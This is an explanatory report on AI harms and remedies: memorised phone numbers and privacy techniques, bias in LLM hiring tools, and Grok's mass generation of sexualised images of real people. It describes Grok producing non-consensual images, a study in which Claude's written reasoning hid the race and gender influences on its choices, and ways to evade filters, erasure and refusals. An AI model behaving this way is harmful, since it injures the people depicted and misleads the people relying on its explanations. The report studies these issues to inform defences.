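Deleting everything the detector flags would therefore remove between three and four harmless strings for every real number. That might be acceptable in a dataset of hundreds of billions of tokens, though it could damage technical documents. The numbers the detector misses are a bigger worry. The researchers checked only samples of what it flagged, so nobody knows how many real numbers would stay in. The detector also doesn't cover numbers from other countries, such as the Israeli developer's.

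Removing duplicates from the training data is a less resource-intensive way to reduce memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. These models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, which can offset some of the resources used to remove duplicates.

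Deduplication has two limits. The software usually looks for long matching passages, so it will miss a phone number that appears on fifty differently worded pages. A model can also memorize a number from a single copy, at least when a company fine-tunes it on a small set of its own records. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports tests in which two small models learned phone numbers this way. Given the text that came before each number, one model reproduced 33.5% of the numbers it had seen once, and the other 44.8%. The second model reproduced over 94% of those it had seen five times. These rates are far higher than Pythia's because fine-tuning concentrates on a few records, so a clinic that fine-tunes a model on patient files faces a much greater risk than the Pythia results suggest.

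### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D be a training dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset without one record. M is a training method that involves some randomness, and S is any set of possible outcomes, such as all those in which the chatbot prints Fernando's number. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

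Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Pr means probability, and e is the constant 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the record can shift the probability of any outcome, so a smaller epsilon gives stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Suppose a model trained without Fernando's record would have a one-in-a-million chance of printing his number by luck. If epsilon is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including his record can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a million, ignoring delta. If epsilon is 10, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the limit rises to about 1 in 45. The real chance may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a serious leak. So a company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating its epsilon tells customers very little about how well their data is protected.

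To provide the guarantee, the training program calculates how each example would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, but it also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn. Developers can compensate by processing many more examples at each step, which takes more computing power.

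Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much differential privacy reduces performance. It has one billion weights, and Google trained it from scratch with an epsilon of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Few customers would accept that loss in a general chatbot, but it may be acceptable when a hospital wants to train a model on medical records.

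VaultGemma's guarantee defines a "record" as one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If Fernando's number appears in five sequences, the effective epsilon for all five together rises from 2 to 10, and the limit rises from 7.4 in a million to 1 in 45. Differential privacy therefore works best when the developer has already removed duplicates from the data.

### Output filters and the right to erasure

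Both measures above come too late for a model that is already in use. An output filter is a program that checks each reply before the user sees it, and a developer can add one in days without retraining. It could block every string that looks like a phone number, but then users couldn't get a hospital's number from a chatbot. A more selective filter would need information about which numbers are private.

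A filter that looks for exact copies is also easy to evade. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could reveal memorised text with small changes in style even when a filter blocked every verbatim copy. For example, a user could ask for the digits to be written as words. Filters that block a particular person's name can also affect others who share it. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

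The law gives Fernando a different way to act. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company processed it unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. This right is valuable because it gives an individual some power over a point of intervention that only the developer controls.

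Erasing someone's data is harder in a language model than in a customer database. Deleting Fernando's number from the training data doesn't change the weights of a model that is already trained, and retraining a leading model for one person would be far too expensive. Researchers are looking for ways to edit the weights directly, as *Private Memorization Editing* does. In practice, a developer may just block the number with a filter, which can leave the information in the model. Even complete removal can have side effects. Borkar and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model retrained without some people's details could memorise details of other people that the earlier model had not revealed.

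A right to erasure also depends on the victim discovering the problem. Fernando learned of it because strangers called him, but the woman hiding from her former partner might learn of it only when he found her. Regulators can act without waiting for a complaint. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, advised that a regulator could in some cases order a company to delete a model it had trained on unlawfully processed data. The threat of losing a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars gives developers a reason to clean the data beforehand.

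These measures suit different parties. A developer preparing a new model should start with deduplication, which requires few resources, and add filtering for personal details even though it is imperfect. A company that fine-tunes on sensitive records has the most reason to use differential privacy. The chatbot's operator could probably help Fernando most, by having the chatbot take a clinic's number only from the clinic's own website and decline to answer if it finds none. This would work whether the model had memorised his number or made it up.

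Memorisation and Fernando's problem also need different tests of whether an intervention worked, because a model could pass the first test and fail the second. To test for memorisation, a developer can take phone numbers from the training data, prompt the model both with the surrounding text and with names alone, and count exact matches before and after the change. For Fernando's problem, someone should ask the chatbot for the numbers of several hundred clinics and compare the answers with the clinics' websites.

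### Options for all 14 categories

The table below gives one technical and one normative option to consider in the fifth step for each category in the 2024 typology. These examples are not proven remedies, and the right choice depends on the particular harm and its cause.

| Category | A technical option | A normative option |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | Retrain after tests on pairs of cases that differ only in group | Make buyers demand results for each group |
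| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | Attach a record of origin to generated images | Require labels on AI-generated political advertisements |
| Unreliable performance | Have the system retrieve and cite source documents | Require a qualified person to approve medical or legal answers |
| Cybersecurity | Limit the files and accounts an AI agent can reach | Make banks and online platforms share reports of scams |
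| Privacy | Remove duplicates and personal details before training | Give people a right to erasure with a deadline |
| Systemic social and economic harms | Add training data in neglected languages | Enforce competition law against exclusive supply deals |
| Legal and regulatory violations | Exclude works whose owners have opted out | Set up collective licences that pay authors |
| Environmental effects and ecological disruption | Send simple requests to smaller models | Require each data centre to report its electricity and water use |
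| Misuse | Block requests for help with weapons | Make sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers |
| Lock-in and opacity | Use standard interfaces so that customers can change models | Give independent auditors a right of access |
| Overdependency | Suggest a break during very long conversations | Ban designs that pressure users to stay |
| Data risks | Record the source and licence of every dataset | Require developers to respect websites' refusals of scraping |
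| Value misalignment | Collect ratings from people in more countries | Consult the public on the rules a chatbot follows |
| Extreme or catastrophic risks | Protect the weights of the most capable models against theft | Require an independent safety review before release |

Technical options are weakest for systemic harms. More training data in a neglected language may help its speakers, but no change to a model will stop one company from dominating a market. Some normative options do not involve AI companies. For example, a seller of synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order whether or not the customer used a model.

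### Procedures, training and institutions as points of intervention

Such examples support what scholars call the sociotechnical argument, that harms come from the interaction of software with people and organisations, so changing any of these may prevent harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute illustrates this with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The government responded to the broken levees around New Orleans with a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, and the new system did not fix those problems.

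Similarly, a company can improve its model without reducing the harm. If recruiters never question the hiring tool's scores, a small remaining bias determines who gets an interview. The employer could train recruiters to challenge scores, require a second reading of some rejected applications, or give applicants someone to appeal to. The Knight First Amendment Institute counts professional training and organisational processes as separate points of intervention. It also calls for outside experts and affected groups to help choose the measures, since companies that manage their own risks tend to prefer measures that suit their existing routines.

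Domínguez Hernández and colleagues likewise object that the strategies most popular with policymakers are mostly technical. Saeri and colleagues counted only 12% of recommended measures as technical or security measures. Both claims can be true, because many of the tests and audits in the other categories are technical work, and how often a measure is recommended doesn't show how much companies and governments spend on it.

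Engineers can fairly reply that sociotechnical advice is often too vague to apply. A programmer can delete graduation dates right away, but cannot do much with an instruction to consider the institutional context. Saeri and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to classify "safety culture" and "company risk culture", which they found hard to translate into separate actions. The Knight First Amendment Institute concedes that engineers may find model-level measures easier to fit into their daily work, but doubts that such measures reduce harm much.

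The reply is a good objection to vague advice, but it does not show that all the causes are in the model. Piorkowski and colleagues, who write for practitioners, also insist on the context of use. They break this context into questions that a team can answer, such as who will use the system, who will see its output and where that output will go. Deliberate attacks through prompts are a smaller concern when only employees can use a model and the company controls how they use it, while a model open to the public needs stronger protection. The IBM team illustrates the method with a few risks and has not measured whether it reduces harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute also relies on examples rather than comparing outcomes.

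A procedure can be as specific as a change to software. "Improve human oversight" is too vague for a recruiter to act on, but an employer could require the recruiter to read every twentieth rejected application without seeing its score, and to record which applicants they would have offered an interview. If those applicants are mostly older, the employer has found a fault in the tool and has a reason to stop using it until the software firm corrects it.

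## What reduces bias in language models, and what does it leave in place?

Hiring is a good case for studying bias in language models because economists already had a way to test for hiring bias. For more than twenty years, they have sent employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compared the replies. Researchers can now give thousands of such pairs to a model, try a remedy and repeat the test. Several remedies reduce the bias that a particular test measures, but the model may still show bias in another task or against an untested group.

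### How bias enters a hiring tool

A model learns from the text its developer collects, and some groups supply very little of it. African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), partly because quality filters remove it.

Training on human feedback can add to a language model's bias. Developers often train a reward model, which predicts the answers people would prefer, and use its scores to adjust the language model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American English than for those in the standard dialect. The reward models also often gave the African American English texts lower scores.

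Bias also depends on how a model is used. A model that treats two groups alike in a simple test may favor one of them when an employer describes its company or asks for only the best tenth of applicants. The firm that makes the hiring software and the employer control these details, so the model's developer can't rule out bias by testing the model alone.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the economists' method. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was common among Black or white Americans. Fourteen models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

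GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave only the white-named applicant a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant a "yes" in 443. That is a gap of 2.1 percentage points, somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

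Newer models do not always favour women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The estimates for men were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. Part of this gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. An employer that tested a model only on interview decisions could miss a gap in its salary estimates.

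These tests use invented applicants. With real ones, American regulators compare selection rates. Suppose a tool recommends 550 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 500 Black applicants for a job. The rates are 55% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 40 ÷ 55, or 0.73, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The gap must also be too large to put down to chance:

z = (0.55 − 0.40) / √[p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/500)]

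Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, 0.5. This gives a z of about 5.5, above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. With a tenth as many applicants in each group, the ratio would still be 0.73, but z would fall to about 1.7. A small employer can therefore have a serious disparity that isn't statistically significant.

### Why two fairness measures can conflict

A tool can treat equally qualified people alike and still fail the four-fifths test. In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a technical certificate.

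| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the certificate | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, interviewed | 54 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
| Applicants without the certificate | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, interviewed | 4 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| Total interviewed | 58 | 34 |

Men and women with the certificate both have a 90% chance of an interview, and those without it both have a 10% chance, so the tool is fair by that measure. But the impact ratio is 34 ÷ 58, or 0.59. To interview equal numbers without dropping any men, the employer would have to invite 24 more women, and only three of the women not yet invited have the certificate. At least 21 invitations would go to women without it, who would then have a far higher chance of an interview than men without it. When one group has a larger share of qualified people, a tool can satisfy both measures only by giving qualified and unqualified applicants the same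 chance, which would make it useless for choosing between them.

The choice between them depends on why fewer women have the certificate. If employers have mostly paid for men's training, a tool that treats certificate holders alike will carry that unfairness into the next job. The employer could also ask whether the job needs the certificate, which no adjustment to the model would show.

A ratio below four-fifths does not by itself prove that an employer broke American law, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

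### Deleting names and adding instructions

Removing names from applications leaves other details that reveal much the same information. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore, changing only details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and favoured those associated with Chinese and white men. Similarly, deleting the 52-year-old accountant's graduation date would not hide her age if her résumé showed that her first job began in 1996.

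Another easy option is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier experiments suggested that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still would under more realistic conditions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés with changed names and tried four warnings against bias. In simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero.

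The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With the same warnings in place, three leading commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. In a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and they persisted even after the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from the company description.

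Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt limited the selection to the top 10% of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its written reasoning, so an employer cannot check a tool for bias by reading its explanations.

### Removing race and gender from the model's calculations

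Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their method, affine concept editing, relies on the finding that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction among these numbers. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts that differ in the race or gender they signal, and average the activations for each group.
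2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction that separates the groups, then rescale it to a length of one. Call it u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Call it b.
4. When the model processes a real application, move its activations, v, to the midpoint.

For one concept, the last step is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where u is the unit vector along the concept's direction, v·u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the average is 4 for male names and −2 for female names, b is 1. Applications at 3.5 and −3 both move to 1, while their components perpendicular to u stay the same.

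The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios, then tested them on real résumés in four models. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse's, a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by less than half a point in two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two.

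This is the strongest result for any technical remedy here, but the method has practical limits. It requires access to a model's internal calculations, so a software firm that rents a model through an API cannot use it unless the developer offers it. The experiments covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, without detailed job descriptions. They did not test age, so they offer no assurance to the accountant.

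### Further training and covert dialect prejudice

Training can also remove the most visible form of a prejudice and leave the rest. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this with 12 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave the models the same thought in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and in standard English, and asked them about the speaker without mentioning race.

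The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with jobs such as cook or guard rather than professor or psychologist. These stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded among Americans since 1933. Yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback, produced only positive stereotypes when the prompt named African Americans directly. The training had made the models' statements about race more acceptable without changing their associations with African American English.

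Language models were still prejudiced against African American English in early 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested, from nine organisations, rated texts in African American English lower on hireability than equivalent texts in standard English, and the gap was statistically significant for 14 of them. All 19 also rated the African American English texts as significantly less professional in tone. Several generations of safety training had not solved the problem by the time of these tests, though the strongest models of late 2026 came out later and might do better.

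Comparing applicants directly makes dialect bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models score 2,019 pairs of tweets, with the same meaning but in different dialects, for traits such as intelligence and politeness. In DeepSeek-V3, the difference between the dialects' scores was about 52% larger on average when the model saw both tweets together. Recruiters use software to rank people against each other, so tests that score one person at a time may understate the bias.

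The team also tried to reduce the prejudice in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by fine-tuning it to give each African American English tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. When the model scored tweets separately, the average gap between the two versions shrank for six of the 12 traits. When it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructions to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied from run to run.

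These experiments used tweets and other short texts, and few people write résumés in dialect. The risk is greater when software assesses how applicants talk, as in chat or recorded interviews. An employer who tested a tool only by swapping names could find a small advantage for Black applicants and miss that the same tool marked many of them down in interviews.

### Discrimination law and the Workday case

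American employment law forbids employers from rejecting people because of their race or sex. It also restricts disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral excludes far more of one group without a sufficient business reason. The restriction on disparate impact matters for software because applicants rarely have evidence that anyone meant to discriminate. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, with unclear consequences for future policy.

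Private lawsuits are still going ahead. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers.

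The ruling allowed the claims to proceed and did not decide whether the software discriminated. Even so, it weakens a vendor's excuse that only the employer makes the decision. If the claims succeed, vendors will have a financial reason to test their tools before selling them.

### Audits in New York and new rules in Colorado and California

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, whether or not a rejected applicant brings a case. Compliance appears to be poor. A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

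Even a completed audit can miss discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor combine data from several employers and jobs into one ratio. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the combined rates could look equal. Combined figures hid the failing positions at pymetrics in the same way. If Black applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have got through. Requiring a separate result for each job would fix this, at least where enough people apply.

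In May 2026 Colorado repealed its AI Act, which had never taken effect, and replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers tools that "make, guide or assist" important decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool and, after a rejection, describe the part it played. Applicants can correct false personal data but not a score or prediction. The accountant, for instance, could correct a wrong employment date but could not use this right to change the low score.

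Enforcement may be lenient at first, because Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. Consumer groups such as EPIC want stronger rules.

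California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. They don't cover an employer whose recruiter understands the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to reach a different decision. This exemption could encourage real human review or lead employers to claim that a hurried glance at the score was enough. It is too early to tell what effect either state's rules will have.

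### When many employers reject the same person

A tool could satisfy every fairness measure above and still shut some people out of work. Suppose five employers each reject 40% of applicants for similar jobs. If they decide independently, someone who applies to all five has about a 1% chance of being rejected by all of them (0.4⁵). If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance is 40%. An auditor who examined any one employer would see a 40% rejection rate in both cases, so detecting the harm requires tracking the same applicants across employers.

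Using different models only partly prevents applicants from being rejected by every employer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a simulated job market in which each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model. Even with 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, and exclusion was considerably worse when every firm used the same model. The simulation probably overstates the problem because it ignores that a person can take only one job. Once the top-ranked applicants had accepted offers, employers would have to look further down their lists.

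The pymetrics records also suggest that, in principle, no applicant has to be rejected by every employer. Bommasani and colleagues had the company run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and an applicant who keeps being rejected may give up before finding an employer whose model recommends them.

Discrimination law covers only part of this harm. It protects people whom employers reject because of characteristics such as race, sex or age, but a shared model might repeatedly reject people for an unusual career path or a way of writing. Removing race and gender from the model's calculations would not help people rejected for these reasons. Employers could reduce the danger by reviewing some rejected applications themselves, but no single employer can see how often others have rejected the same person.

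Bommasani and colleagues urge legislators to consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, as European law already requires of very large online platforms. They fear that their own findings will make other vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

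## What stops models from producing sexual images of real people?

The chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people around New Year 2026. Outsiders could count them within weeks because they appeared in public, unlike most bias in hiring. The 2024 typology would class the images as misuse, but that category is too broad to point to a remedy. Tracing the steps from a model's training data to a picture on someone's screen is more useful.

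### What Grok produced, and who counted it

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users could ask that account to alter a photo of someone, for instance by removing their clothes, putting them in a bikini or changing their pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that requests surged after 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

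For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 of these images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That suggests a total of about three million sexualised images. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children.

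CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children from the 101 in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so nobody knows how many of the images were illegal, though Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all of them child sexual abuse material.

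The research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, as Computer Weekly reports. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger.

None of these methods could establish whether the person in a picture was real or had consented to it, so the totals are not counts of victims. But many of the people pictured were real. On 5 January, one woman demanded that Grok delete a sexualised picture of her, writing that she had never given permission. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even if only a small share of Grok's images showed real people without their consent, Grok posted more of those images in nine days than the forum held videos.

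### How X and the regulators responded

On 8 January X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users. (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the date as 9 January.) The number of images fell sharply, but the restriction did not require the consent of the person in the photo. On 14 January X said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports a narrower promise, to stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal.

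Conger and colleagues found that after the restrictions, Grok ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Reuters later found that Grok would sexualise people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June the platform was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

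Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing intimate image abuse, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had issued no provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

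The investigation also excludes the separate Grok service, which X had left unrestricted. Ofcom cannot examine that service for producing such images because the Act does not cover that form of generation, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in the three annual risk reports that X had published. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission had not reached a decision in its investigation of X by 3 December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared.

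### Cleaning the training data

Developers can intervene first by choosing which images a model learns from. The best-known failure involved LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images that a German non-profit published in 2022. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on part of this collection. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries he suspected were child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, but this did not change models that had already been trained.

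Deleting abusive images from the training data spares the children in them from further copying. But the model may still be able to make similar images, because it can combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary photos of children. To prevent that, a developer has to remove all pictures of one kind or the other. The company behind Stable Diffusion tried a strict nudity filter for version 2.0 in late 2022, but relaxed it in the next version after users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people.

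Vergnolle notes that xAI has been accused of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. Whether or not this is true, filtering nudity out of the training data would not have prevented most of the bikini pictures, because a model can learn what swimwear looks like from any clothing catalogue.

### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure changes a model that already knows how to draw something unwanted. Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, while the words of the prompt steer what emerges. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and colleagues retrain a copy of the model so that the unwanted word steers the image the other way. Whenever the prompt contains the concept c, the copy learns to aim for this estimate of the noise:

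ε(x, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here x is the half-finished image, t is the step, and ε is the original model's estimate of the noise. The part in square brackets is the difference the word makes to that estimate, and η sets how strongly the copy reverses it. Suppose the original estimate for one point in the image is 0.5 without the word "nudity" and 0.7 with it. If η is 1, the copy learns to estimate 0.3.

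Concept erasure works fairly well against ordinary prompts but poorly against determined users. In *To Generate or Not?* (2023), Zhang and colleagues tried 142 prompts likely to produce nudity on an erased model and got nude images from about 20% of them. When they used a program to find changes to the prompts that would defeat the erasure, the figure rose to 76%. That year, Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods and recovered the supposedly erased concepts from all of them. The methods made the concepts harder to reach but left much of the knowledge in the weights.

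Erasure is also poorly suited to what happened on X. A developer could erase nudity from a model, but erasing swimwear would spoil holiday advertisements and harmless family pictures. An image is abusive because the person in it did not consent, and a model cannot learn to recognise that from the image alone.

### Refusing requests, checking images and matching copies

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also refuse requests. Grok's switch from bikinis to leotards shows why a rule about particular garments is weak. Under a broader rule, the company would refuse any request to make the clothing in a photo of a real person more revealing. This would block some harmless edits, such as showing an online shop's customer in swimwear, unless the shop could reliably confirm that the customer was the person in the photo.

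The company can also add an output filter for images. A program called a classifier estimates how likely a finished image is to be sexual, and the filter withholds the image if that likelihood is too high. This was clearly feasible for Grok, since a few journalists sorted half a million of its images using two AI models. Classifiers make mistakes, though, and one that caught 95% of the 1.8 million images in the Times estimate would still have let Grok post 90,000. Adding a rule against undressing people in uploaded photos would reduce that number, because an image would have to get past both safeguards.

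Matching deals with images that already exist. Software reduces a picture to a short code, or hash, that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Platforms compare the hashes of new uploads with a list and block the matches. Through the free service StopNCII.org, an adult can create the hash on their own phone without uploading the picture. A new fake has a hash that isn't on the list, so matching could not have stopped Grok from making any of these images. It can stop someone from reposting a known image if the victim has found it and the platform uses the list.

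### Why downloadable models weaken these measures

Refusals and output checks work only if whoever runs the model wants to keep them. People who download a model's weights and run it themselves can leave out a filter that runs as a separate program. They can also train the model a little further on pictures of their choice to undo its refusals or restore a concept that was erased from it. Filtering the original training data is harder to undo because users then have to train the model to produce something it never learned, but they can still do it.

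Nudifiers, websites that undress people in uploaded photos, already use open-weight models. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2 December 2026) reported that at least two of the ten most-visited nudifiers sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. There is a wider dispute over whether developers should publish weights at all, since open models also have large benefits.

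### Criminal offences

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. In England and Wales, sharing such images has been a specific offence since 2024, and creating or requesting one has been an offence since February 2026. The law there therefore covers a fake that someone makes in private and never posts, which the Take It Down Act does not.

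A European Union directive gives member countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes when sharing them is likely to cause serious harm. It does not require them to punish someone who makes an image but doesn't share it.

Police in the United States have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn of the technology site Techdirt. Victims are also suing xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users. Prosecution can punish an offender and may deter others, but investigators have to identify the offender first, and most nudifier users are anonymous.

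### Removal deadlines and the risk of false complaints

Since 19 May 2026 the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image, and any copies they can find, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the deadline, and victims can complain to it about platforms that miss it, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. Newsroom America reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May. The number of letters does not show how many images platforms removed or how quickly.

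*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain now has a 48-hour deadline too, but the EU has none. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

A short deadline can also help people suppress lawful posts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects that the Act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest a complaint. US copyright law provides one, and also penalises people who knowingly make false claims. Platforms risk a fine if they leave up an illegal picture but have legal protection if they remove a lawful one in good faith, so their safest policy is to delete whatever anyone reports. A politician might report satire or an embarrassing photo to get it removed. In 2025 President Trump told Congress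 that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was.

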